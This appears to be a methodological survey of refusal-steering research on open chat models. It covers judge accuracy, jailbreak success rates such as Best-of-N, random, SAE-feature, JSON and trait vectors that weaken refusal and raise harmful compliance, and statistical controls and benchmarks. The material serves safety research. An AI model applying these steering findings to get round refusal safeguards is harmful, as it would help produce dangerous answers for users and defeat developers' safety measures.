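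Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that a judge labels correctly. If the judge gets only 57 of the remaining 100 right, its overall accuracy is still 95.7 percent. Zhou and colleagues' audit may contain a similar split. Their first judge made 7 errors about unsafe compliance in 185 answers, but 164 of those answers were refusals. If all 7 errors were among the other 21, the judge was right about only two thirds of the answers that needed judgement.

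Because of this selection, the study also cannot measure how often StrongREJECT misses harmful answers. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as harm, because people rated whether a model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work. An answer with "significant caveats, disclaimers, or incomplete instructions" gets a 3 and so counts as harmful, though a judge scoring usable help could reasonably rate it as not harmful.

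One passage describes the dataset as 1,437 harmful answers (78 percent) and 5,205 harmless ones (22 percent). The percentages must be swapped, since 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22 percent. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that higher ratings were rarer, and a balanced subset of 2,746 answers needs 1,373 from each class, just under the 1,437 harmful ones available.

The corrected percentages strengthen one of the paper's points. People agreed with StrongREJECT on only about 22 percent of the answers it marked as harmful. This figure directly estimates the judge's precision, so the restriction to positive labels does not distort it as it does the accuracy figures. But it depends on which attacks and models produced the answers, so a steering study could find a much higher or lower figure.

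Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to be wrong about the same answers. When three of them were wrong about an answer, the fourth's accuracy fell from slightly above 50 percent to as low as 17 percent. If their errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed the same. Agreement between several of these judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between judges whose errors are independent.

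### When the ranking reverses

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure comparable things and each measures its target accurately. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would violate the first condition, however many patients took part. A judge can violate the second even if it is consistent, because it is only a proxy for the real criterion of harm. In the paper's example, counting every answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as harmful would be precise but completely uninformative.

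Both conditions become harder to meet when researchers make many attempts at each request and count a success if any attempt works. A rate based on the best of 50 attempts measures something different from a rate based on one. The judge also has more chances to be wrong, as it does when researchers try many steering strengths on each prompt.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the automatic judge gave Best-of-N the highest success rate of all the attacks. The paper then multiplies each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, which moves Best-of-N to last place. The order can reverse because the judge's precision differed between attacks. For example, if attack A has a measured rate of 80 percent and a precision of 30 percent, and attack B has a measured rate of 50 percent and a precision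 of 70 percent, the adjusted rates are 24 percent for A and 35 percent for B.

Multiplying by precision is a rough adjustment and may understate Best-of-N's success rate. If 22 percent of positive labels are correct and a request has ten of them, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.78^10, or 92 percent, assuming independent errors. Errors on answers to the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance is probably between 22 and 92 percent. The adjustment also ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. The size of the reversal is therefore uncertain, but the researchers' advice to collect several positive answers per request before declaring success is sound.

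Steering studies that test many settings and keep the best one face a milder version of the same risk, because this favours both settings that work and settings whose answers the judge mislabels. Testing on new prompts does not remove this bias, because the judge will mislabel the new answers in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two setups, one in which the same judge selects the best answer and grades it, and one in which a separate scorer selects it. A separate scorer helps only when it and the judge make different mistakes, and the judges in the Coin Flip study often made the same mistakes.

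## Do random or unrelated steering vectors weaken refusal?

Researchers often repeat a refusal intervention with a random vector to show that refusal depends on the particular direction they found. The random vector usually has little effect. When Leung ablated one, the model still refused every harmful prompt, and when Reblitz-Richardson removed five random directions from OLMo, none of the model's 100 decisions changed.

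Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, reported that random vectors weaken refusal. They added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to chat models that complied with none of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts when unsteered. In an early version of the paper, Llama-3 8B complied with an average of 17 percent of the prompts across the vectors, and Qwen2.5-7B with 10 percent. Vectors from sparse-autoencoder features had a similar effect, even when the feature represented something harmless such as brand identity.

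Three later studies report weaker refusal with vectors built for a specific purpose. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards structured (JSON) output and towards complying with harmless requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy and self-awareness. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) tried to remove whatever weakens refusal from the vectors for three such traits.

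All four studies add vectors to open chat models. The last column gives either the harmful compliance rate without and with the vector, or the change in that rate.

| Study | Models | Vectors | Vector length | Harmful prompts | Judge | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, early version | Llama-3 8B; Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 random | longer than an average activation | 100 | Qwen3-8B | 0 → 17% (10 to 24); 0 → 10% (4 to 16) |
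| Korznikov and colleagues, early version | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 SAE features | longer than an average activation | 100 | Qwen3-8B | 0 → 11% (5 to 17) |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2 7B; Llama-3 8B; Gemma 7B | JSON format; compliance | for JSON, enough to match prompts that ask for JSON | 400 | HarmBench classifier | over 80% when combined with automated attacks |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2 7B; Gemma 7B; four Qwen2.5 models | 9 traits | close to natural length | 100 | GPT-4o mini | average change of 1.5 to 4.2 points, up or down |
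| Li and Kasneci | Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen2.5-14B; Llama-3.1 8B | 3 traits | scaled for each model | 100, plain and under six attacks | StrongREJECT | 24.5 → 35.0%; 9.0 → 26.8%; 1.5 → 12.5% |

The intervals in brackets are not from the paper. They account for uncertainty from sampling 100 prompts and assume that the model complies with a given prompt under every vector or under none, so the true intervals are probably narrower. The figures for trait vectors are averages over traits, strengths or attacks, and don't include enough information to calculate an interval.

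Only one of Xiong and colleagues' two vectors, the JSON vector, is unrelated to safety, which makes it the better test. The other, a compliance vector, is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its effect on harmful requests mostly repeats the 2024 finding. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61–69 percent to 69–81 percent, depending on the model, an improvement a developer might want. But the headline rates come from automated attacks that rewrite a request repeatedly, so they combine the effects of the vector and the attack. The introduction also describes the largest result inconsistently, as an increase of "up to 99%" and as a rate of nearly 99 percent.

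Xiong and colleagues suggest that benign steering makes the model less likely to open its answer with a refusal. This is plausible for steering toward JSON, because a JSON answer has to start with a bracket, which rules out opening with "I'm sorry". If that is the whole explanation, asking for JSON in the prompt should weaken refusal about as much as the vector does.

### Adding a vector disturbs a model far more than removing one

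The random controls that showed no effect on refusal mostly removed a direction, while Korznikov and colleagues added one, which can disturb the activation far more. Removing a random direction in Llama-3 8B typically turns the activation by only about one degree, because the activation has such a small component along that direction. Adding a random vector as long as the activation turns it by about 45 degrees, because the two are almost perpendicular.

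A turn that large could weaken refusal even if the random vector is unrelated to refusal. Each layer in these models rescales its input to a standard length before using it. The addition makes the activation √2 times as long, so rescaling reduces every earlier signal, including any refusal signal, to 71 percent of its former strength. Each vector also seems to interfere with particular prompts. Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector's success on one category of harmful request did little to predict its success on others, whereas dilution alone would make the model comply with the same borderline prompts under almost every vector.

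Leung, like Khindkar and Povarova, added random vectors to harmless prompts. Their results show that random vectors rarely cause refusal, but only a test on harmful prompts can show whether they prevent it. Most of the apparent conflict between the old controls and *The Rogue Scalpel* arises because they measured different things.

Vector length probably accounts for some of the rest. A control usually has the same length as the refusal vector. When the refusal vector is a difference in means, it tends to be shorter than the activations used to compute it, because subtracting one average from another cancels what they share. *The Rogue Scalpel* instead scaled its vectors to the activations. Its early version reports 2 to 27 percent harmful compliance, depending on the model and prompt, and its revised version reports 1 to 13 percent. The revision describes its vector sizes as moderate, which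 may explain the lower range.

### Averages, worst cases and broken text

Korznikov and colleagues also report that 817 of 1,000 SAE features broke through refusal on at least one prompt. This sounds much worse than the averages, but each feature had 100 chances. If every feature had succeeded on each prompt with a probability of only 1.7 percent, we would expect

1 − 0.983^100 ≈ 0.82

or about 820 features with at least one success. The strongest feature, which succeeded on 35 prompts, is harder to put down to repeated chances. Even if all the features had a true success rate of 11 percent, the best of 1,000 would succeed on only about 22 prompts. Some features therefore weaken refusal much more than others, and an average over features says little about the risk from a particular one.

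Li and Kasneci found the same gap between average and worst-case results when they steered Llama-3.1 8B towards their three traits. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5 to 12.5 percent on average, but from 4.7 to 51.2 percent in the worst case. A developer needs to test the specific vector they plan to use, and a researcher who wants a control needs the whole distribution of effects across vectors.

The evidence that SAE features are more dangerous than random vectors is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAE features raised compliance by 2 to 4 points more than random vectors did, but they made the comparison on a single harmful prompt. Testing 1,000 vectors on that prompt gives a precise result for that prompt only. In the revised abstract, they describe benign features as having harmful potential comparable to that of random vectors, which fits the evidence better.

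Incoherent text cannot explain the weaker refusal in *The Rogue Scalpel*. A phrase list can mistake such text for a lost refusal, but Korznikov and colleagues told their judge to mark incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, which lowers the measured effect. People agreed with the judge on 94 of 100 answers it had marked as harmful. If that precision held for every model, the share of answers judged harmful for Llama-3 8B would fall only from 17 to 16 percent. The check didn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed.

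Li and colleagues left incomprehensible answers out of the calculation, which can raise the rate of harmful answers. If 10 of 100 answers are harmful and 20 are incomprehensible, the rate is 10/80, or 12.5 percent, instead of 10 percent. But the effect here is small, because in almost all of their test runs fewer than 5 percent of answers were incomprehensible.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

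Li and colleagues argue that trait vectors weaken refusal because they partly point against the refusal direction. They built each trait vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers and found a refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' procedure. They then compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with how quickly harmful compliance rose as steering strength increased.

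On plain harmful prompts, the correlation between a vector's alignment with the refusal direction and harmful compliance ranged from −0.78 to −0.96 across the six models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised harmful compliance, and vectors that pointed along it lowered compliance. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, so a value of −0.92 has a 95 percent interval of about −0.66 to −0.98. When the prompt also told the model how to begin its answer, there was almost no correlation in the smallest model (0.15), but it was −0.92 or stronger in the other five.

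These correlations are better evidence than the average change of 1.5 to 4.2 points. That average ignores the sign of each change, so it would be above zero even if steering had no consistent effect. If steering flipped the outcomes of ten prompts out of 100, each in a random direction, the expected absolute change would be about 2.5 points. The paper also seems inconsistent about the size of the effect without an attack. The caption of its first figure says self-awareness steering alone raised harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-14B from 4 to 42 percent, but the text says changes on plain prompts were typically below 15 points.

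Reversing the sign of a trait vector roughly reversed its effect. This is hard to explain by general disturbance, because that should weaken refusal whichever way the vector points. The effects on harmless requests are also consistent with the vector's direction mattering. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced false refusals, while a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, increased them.

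Removing the trait vectors' overlap with the refusal direction reduced the average change by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model, though it should have eliminated the change if that overlap were the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has other directions, or that later layers recreate the removed component. The first explanation is consistent with the cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues, since a trait vector that points against one refusal direction may well point against nearby ones. Random flips could also keep the average change above zero, but they would not explain large remaining changes. For example, with the prescribed opening, the average change in Qwen2.5-14B fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

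Korznikov and colleagues tested the same idea on their 30 most harmful SAE features and found a mean cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction. They reject simple alignment as the main cause. Their result is compatible with those for trait vectors, because the two kinds of vector may weaken refusal in different ways. A low cosine is also less conclusive when the vector is long, because the shift along the refusal direction is the cosine times the vector's length. With a cosine of 0.027, a vector twice as long as the activation shifts the activation along that direction by about 5 percent of the activation's length. Whether that shift is negligible depends on how far apart refused and answered prompts lie along the refusal direction.

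Steering against refusal can also affect other behaviour. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods on three models, found that it often worsened moral judgement, by up to 26 percent.

### Removing the safety cost

Li and Kasneci used gradient descent to learn which direction to remove from each trait vector, rather than assuming it was the known refusal direction. Training rewarded directions whose removal from the vector kept the steered model refusing harmful prompts. Two constraints limited changes to the vector's intended effect and increases in refusals of harmless prompts.

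| Average harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original trait vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vectors | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained direction removed from the vectors | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 45 percent of the increase in Qwen2.5-14B but only 13 to 15 percent in the other two models. Removing the trained direction undid 93 percent in Llama and more than all of it in both Qwen models. The training used three simple attacks, and the test added three new automated ones. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce how much a trait vector weakens safety.

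Li and Kasneci also conclude that the harmful part of a trait vector is separable from the useful part, which is less certain. Removing a direction from a vector can give it a component that it never had. Suppose the first of two numbers represents a trait and the second represents refusal. The trait vector (1, 0) has no effect on refusal. Removing its component along (0.6, −0.8) gives

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

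The new vector keeps 64 percent of the trait and now promotes refusal. Training could have produced such a vector because it rewards refusal even above the unsteered level. The fall from 24.5 to 15.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B looks more like the result of added refusal than of a removed defect. Adding an ordinary refusal vector to the trait vector, under the same two constraints, would test whether the trained direction does more than add refusal.

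### What a control must match

To show that an effect is specific to one direction, researchers have to treat the control vector the same way as the real one. They should add or remove both vectors at the same layers and tokens, on the same prompts, and use the same judge for the answers. If they picked the refusal direction as the best of 160 candidates, they should also pick the best of 160 random vectors, or test both on fresh prompts.

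The number of random vectors matters too. A simple test ranks the real vector among the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of controls)

With five random vectors, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6 (about 0.17), even if the real vector beats all of them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random vectors. A few controls can still be convincing when the real vector's effect is much larger than theirs, but then the evidence is the size of the gap rather than the test.

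Equal length does not guarantee equal disturbance, since a model reacts more strongly to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match vectors by how much they change the model's output on neutral prompts. They measure this with the KL divergence, which compares the probability p of each possible next token before steering with its probability q afterwards:

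KL = Σ p log(p/q)

A small push of strength c along a unit vector v disturbs the output by roughly ½c² × s(v), where s(v) is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If the model is a quarter as sensitive to a random direction as to the real one, the random vector needs twice the strength to disturb the output equally. A random control of equal length would then be too weak, and the comparison would exaggerate how much the effect depends on the real vector's direction.

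### Controls built from the same data

Luo and colleagues tested their method on a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 320 vectors in random directions, 320 drawn from the eight directions in which activations vary most, and 320 sign-randomised vectors. The real vector is an average of differences between 128 pairs of examples. For each sign-randomised vector, the researchers gave each pair's difference a 50% chance of being reversed, then averaged again. This keeps the data and the method but scrambles which example in each pair counts as sycophantic.

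All 960 controls changed the output on neutral prompts about as much as the real vector did. The real vector moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23.

| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Main activation directions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
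| Sign-randomised | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5 percent of the sycophancy vector's effect. Reporting only the total would credit the sycophancy vector with an effect that a typical random vector partly produces. Reversing the sycophancy vector moved the preference by −3.90, so most of its effect depends on direction.

The real vector did not clearly beat the sign-randomised ones. The p-value was 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had fixed in advance. But many of these controls closely resemble the vector they are supposed to test. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and all four that beat it had cosines above 0.80. Using more pairs would not solve this. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of the real vector, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

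A = √(mean of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(mean of |dᵢ|²)

The formula does not include the number of pairs because random reversals shrink the vector's component along u and its total length at the same rate. Scaling the vector back up therefore scales up that component too.

Refusal vectors would probably have the same problem. For Gemma 2 9B, 2σ²/D² is about 2.7, based on the sampling figures given earlier. If researchers paired harmful and harmless prompts at random, A would be about 1/√(1 + 2.7), or 0.52. Random directions are therefore an easy control to beat, but sign-randomised vectors can be too similar to the real vector for a fair test. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines alongside the p-value.

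They also checked whether the vector made models more truthful or merely more inclined to contradict the user. Across two models and two scoring methods, it helped in all four cases when the user was wrong, but did harm in three of them when the user was right. The equivalent check for refusal is to also run every vector on harmless prompts, as Li and colleagues did.

Their main comparison covers one model, one layer and one behaviour, and none of their tests concerns refusal. A vector can pass the full test, since one that steers models from English to French did so in two models.

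### What the evidence supports, and one experiment for the rest

Removing a random direction hardly affects refusal, but adding a vector about as long as the activations can weaken it, whatever the vector represents. On average, random vectors have a far smaller effect than the refusal direction. In Llama-3 8B, random vectors led to harmful answers on 17 percent of prompts, while ablating the refusal direction left 85 percent of answers unsafe by Llama Guard 2's labels. The interventions and judges differ, but not enough to explain so large a gap. *The Rogue Scalpel* therefore does not overturn the 2024 result, but it casts doubt on any claim based on an added vector removing 10 or 15 percent of refusals if random vectors weren't also tested on harmful prompts.

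The sign reversals show that the effects of trait vectors depend on their direction. It remains unclear whether vectors made for harmless purposes weaken refusal more than random vectors that disturb the model equally, because Li and colleagues compared traits only with one another and with no steering, and Korznikov and colleagues matched vectors by length rather than by how much they disturbed the model.

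One experiment could show whether a format vector weakens refusal because of its direction or because it disturbs the model. Researchers would steer a model on harmful prompts it normally refuses, using format vectors, trait vectors and several hundred random vectors, each also with its sign reversed. They would scale the vectors to produce the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, and repeat the test at several levels of divergence. Answers would be labelled as refusal, harmful help or incoherent text, and people would check a sample. If a format vector weakens refusal no more than most random vectors, whichever sign it has, the disturbance is the cause and developers should limit how hard they steer. If it weakens refusal more than nearly all of them and strengthens it when reversed, its direction is the cause, and developers would have reason to correct the vector itself.

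## What should a study report so that others can compare it?

Several disputes in the earlier sections are still open because a paper left out something that its researchers knew or could easily have found out. Each of these missing details is worth reporting.

At a minimum, a study should report how often the unaltered model refuses. Without this baseline, the compliance rates in some of the small reruns are hard to interpret. The study should measure the baseline for every model, using the same prompts, system prompt and judge as for the intervention.

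Readers also need the exact settings, which for Llama-3 70B differ between Arditi's forum comment and the 2024 paper. A paper should state its chat template, system prompt, layer, token position and steering formula, and the rule used to choose the steering vector from the candidates. It could also include the vector itself, since a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up only about 8 kilobytes.

A file with one row per prompt and one column per condition would let others run the paired tests that Chandrahas could not run. They could also leave out the prompts that a model never refused, or check whether two interventions affect the same prompts.

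Results at several steering strengths would show whether two directions behave alike throughout or, like the 11 refusal directions in Gemma, only seem to when steering is strong. Papers define α differently, but results across the full range of strengths would still let readers compare two methods at the strengths where they cause equal over-refusal.

A study should report its judge's accuracy for each condition as well as overall. Khan and colleagues' phrase list was much less accurate at high steering strengths, which only a check at each strength could reveal. People should therefore label a sample of outputs from every condition, and a second judge should relabel the main results. The study should also test random vectors the same way as the real vector, on the same harmful prompts.

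The choice of which models to report can mislead readers even when every number is right. If an effect exists in half of all models, a team that tests six and describes only the three where it worked will report success in three out of three. Researchers can avoid this by listing models from several families before the first run and then reporting what happened with each one. For example, Leung reported Gemma 3 1B as untestable, and Foo and Lee named the audio model they dropped.

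### One result, reported twice

In this invented example, a team steers a chat model towards short answers and reports that "with the brevity vector, Model A refused only 68 percent of harmful prompts".

A single refusal percentage for Model A with a steering vector has several possible explanations. The model may refuse that often without the vector, or any vector might have had the same effect. The judge may miss short refusals such as "No", which contain no stock phrase. Strong steering may also have produced gibberish.

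In the full version, the team names seven models from seven families in advance and sets a minimum baseline refusal rate of 60 percent. Model G refuses only 31 percent of prompts, so the team reports it as untestable. The other six each answer the same 200 prompts with and without the vector. The team fixes the layer in advance and uses the highest strength at which no more than 2 percent of answers to a separate set of validation prompts are incoherent. For comparison, it also tests 39 random vectors, each scaled to disturb the output on neutral prompts as much as the real vector does.

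| Model | Prompts refused, before → after | Refusals lost; gained | Drop in points (standard error) | Random vectors with at least as large a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 184 → 136 | 52; 4 | 24 (3.3) | 0 of 39 |
| B | 190 → 174 | 20; 4 | 8 (2.4) | 3 of 39 |
| C | 196 → 166 | 32; 2 | 15 (2.7) | 0 of 39 |
| D | 150 → 146 | 14; 10 | 2 (2.4) | 24 of 39 |
| E | 178 → 142 | 42; 6 | 18 (3.2) | 0 of 39 |
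| F | 188 → 178 | 16; 6 | 5 (2.3) | 9 of 39 |

Model A's baseline of 92 percent rules out the first explanation, and its 52 lost refusals against 4 new ones rule out chance. None of the 39 random vectors had as large an effect, so general disturbance is an unlikely cause in Model A, but it remains plausible in Models B, D and F.

The human labels help correct for the judge's errors on short refusals. In 100 of Model A's unsteered answers, the judge missed one refusal. In 100 steered answers, it missed four and wrongly counted one. It therefore undercounted refusals by 1 point before steering and 3 points after, so about 2 of the 24 points are labelling error. The 95 percent interval for this correction is −3 to 7 points, so most of the drop remains. The drop measured with a second judge is 22 points.

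At half the strength, Model A's drop is 11 points. At double the strength, it is 40 points, but 30 percent of the answers are incoherent. The main result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky choice of strength or on incoherent answers. The full version still can't show whether a written request for short answers would have the same effect, or whether the result would hold for other kinds of harmful prompt.

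### From six models to the next one

The team can also use the six drops to predict the effect on other models. Pooling all 1,200 prompts would hide the differences between models, so the team estimates each model's effect separately and treats the six estimates as the data. The estimates average 12 points, with a standard deviation of 8.4.

Part of that spread is sampling error, because 200 prompts give an imperfect estimate for each model. The variance of the six estimates is 70.8, and the average of their squared standard errors is 7.7. Subtracting one from the other gives the variance of the true effects between models:

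τ² = 70.8 − 7.7 = 63.1

The true effects therefore have a standard deviation τ of about 8 points. The 95 percent interval for the average effect is

12 ± 2.57 × 8.4/√6, or about 3 to 21 points

A developer with a new model needs a prediction interval instead. This has to allow for the spread between models as well as the uncertainty in the average, whose variance is 70.8/6 = 11.8:

12 ± 2.57 × √(63.1 + 11.8), or about −10 to 34 points

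So the vector weakens refusal on average, but in a new model it might have no effect or strengthen refusal. Someone who read only about Model A would expect a drop of 17 to 31 points.

Testing more models narrows the interval for the average much more than it narrows the prediction interval. With 20 models and the same spread, the interval for the average would shrink to about ±4 points, but the prediction interval would still be ±17. It can never fall much below ±16, because the models themselves differ.

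The plain average works here because the standard errors are similar and much smaller than the spread between models. If several models came from the same family, the team should average within each family first. The prediction interval assumes that the new model resembles the ones tested and that true effects follow a roughly normal distribution, though six models are too few to confirm this distribution. The interval doesn't cover models that rarely refuse, such as G.

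### Showing that nothing changed

Model D's drop of 2 points is not significant, but that doesn't show that the vector leaves Model D alone. To claim this, the team must first decide how small a change counts as no change, for example 5 points in either direction. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against a fall of 5 points or more and one against a rise of 5 points or more. Both succeed when the 90 percent interval lies entirely inside the margin. For Model D the interval is

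2 ± 1.645 × 2.4, or about −2 to 6 points

The upper end of the confidence interval is above 5 points, so the test fails. It would pass with a margin of 10 points, which is why the team has to choose the margin before seeing the data. If the true effect is zero and the outcome changes on 12 percent of prompts, the test needs about 410 prompts to have 80 percent power with a margin of 5 points.

By this standard, some claims of "no difference" in the refusal literature are weak. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that extra directions add little control over safety refusals, but they used so few prompts that this finding would probably fail the test with a 5-point margin.

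*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes equivalence tests in a wider procedure for checking whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, where the measured difference should be zero. Kaplan then causes changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice with a rising share of subtly harmful answers. When the method detects no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. A refusal study could copy this by running the unaltered model twice and then removing a quarter, half and all of the refusal component.

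One of Kaplan's results shows that a finding of "no change" may hold only in the setting tested. With reasoning switched on, as it is by default, Qwen's answers did not shift until 90 percent of the training data was harmful. Testing only in that setting would have missed that the same fine-tuned models changed steadily as the harmful share rose when reasoning was switched off. The study covers only two small models, and Kaplan chose two of its three test topics because they had shown the clearest shifts in a preliminary run, though the test questions were new.

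### Checking results while the study runs

An ordinary 95 percent interval assumes that researchers fixed the number of prompts in advance. If they check after every batch and stop once the result is significant, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten equally spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 19 percent.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies intervals that avoid this problem to experiments on model internals. These anytime-valid intervals have at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once, so researchers can look and stop whenever they like. The simplest version divides the allowed error rate δ among all possible sample sizes. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n tests is the average plus or minus

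√(log(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

The δₙ for all values of n add up to δ, so the total risk of error stays at 5 percent. But the intervals are very wide, partly because a paired difference can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the width. Model A's result would become 24 ± 38 points instead of 24 ± 6.5.

A better version works like a series of bets. For each possible true average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will fall above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval excludes every m for which the gambler has reached 20 units. The intervals are much narrower with this method when the scores vary little.

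Asiaee used both versions to test the claim that restoring a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small recovers at least 90 percent of a behaviour on average. The betting version confirmed the claim after 102 runs and the simple version after 1,875. Refusal outcomes often vary more from prompt to prompt than these scores did, so the reduction in runs would probably be smaller for refusal studies. The experiments covered only GPT-2 Small and a network that recognises handwritten digits.

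For a fixed set such as JailbreakBench's 100 prompts, an ordinary confidence interval is fine if the team runs the whole set. Anytime-valid intervals are more useful when researchers can keep generating prompts until the result looks clear. Neither corrects for a bad judge or an unrepresentative prompt set.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, also registered in advance how many tests each claim should need. On seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits and one refusal mechanism, and 89 percent needed a number of tests within the predicted range. The number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the claim's threshold, and roughly the same holds for refusal rates. For example, a claim that ablation removes at least 90 percent of refusals takes about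 four times as many tests if the true share is 92.5 percent as if it is 95 percent.

### Shared benchmarks

Many of these comparisons would be easier if every team used the same prompts, models and judges. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers one such setup, SteerScope, which compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most of the methods are meant to make the model express a concept from a list of 500. SteerScope's 15 measures cover how well this works and what else changes, including fluency, general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests. In both models, no activation-steering method elicited the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing larger side effects.

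SteerScope follows several of the practices above. It tests methods at a range of strengths on the same examples and includes a control vector computed from randomly divided training data. Its two models come from the same family, which is its main limit for refusal research. All single-layer interventions use layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but halfway through the 9B model. A method may therefore do worse in one model just because the layer suits it less.

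Yang, Jiang and colleagues say that older benchmarks leave out different things. AxBench covers 500 concepts, but the only side effects it checks for are changes in fluency and instruction following. FaithSteer-BENCH tests each method at a single strength, and SteeringSafety focuses on safety. This makes it hard to combine a method's results from two of these benchmarks.

Shared benchmarks are better suited to ranking methods than to establishing facts about refusal. They make methods comparable by fixing choices that would otherwise differ, but this also hides how much those choices matter. If ten teams use the same 100 prompts and the same layer, their agreement is no evidence that the finding would hold with other prompts or layers.

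### Claims that exceed their evidence

A paper can report every number properly and still draw too strong a conclusion. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often interpretability papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. It sorts claims into three levels. For refusal, the lowest-level claim is that some activations predict refusal, and the next is that changing them changes refusal on the tested prompts. The highest level covers claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt if its activations had been different, and claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique.

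Their pilot study covered 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, assigned one level to each claim's method and one to its wording. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 99 of the 185 claims it could score (53.5 percent). The share falls to 47 percent without phrases that may just be convention, such as "the circuit".

The range of 47 to 54 percent that Joshi and colleagues call robust understates the uncertainty. When they reran the same model with a fixed prompt, it flagged overstated wording in only 41.9 percent of claims. Ratings from seven language models agreed only moderately on the size of the gap, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coding also ignores hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes".

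The figure therefore measures how a quick reader might interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. They also list the 2024 refusal study by Arditi and colleagues among papers that describe mere associations in stronger terms. That seems unfair, because their coding guide places "mediates" at the level of interventions and Arditi and colleagues did intervene, though the word "single" in the paper's title is harder to defend.

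Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions that connect an experiment to its causal conclusion, for example that altering one component does not activate a dormant backup. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where one would rarely appear. The first audit is therefore the better evidence, even though it had one coder and a hand-picked sample.

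### Automated reproduction

Reruns are scarce partly because they take skilled work and bring little credit. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system of AI agents that designs and runs interpretability experiments. To test the system, they gave it one claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code. Three experts and two language models then scored its handling of data, experimental design, execution and analysis.

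The experts' average scores ranged from 83 percent for design to 92 percent for execution. Mechanist scored 67 percent on safety claims, while Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 48 percent. The safety scores come from very few papers, because the 16 papers cover nine topics.

These scores measure how well the system ran its experiments, not how many of the original claims held up. A careful experiment can contradict a paper and still score well. However, one criterion is whether the conclusion agrees with the original or plausibly explains the difference, so the scores may slightly favour agreement.

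Agents also make choices that can change the result. For one claim, Claude Code replaced the specified steering technique with another. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. An agent may therefore fail to replicate a finding because it tested something else. Agents did worse in astrophysics, scoring just above 20 percent on reproducing papers in *ReplicationBench* (2025), though with older models and a different scoring method.

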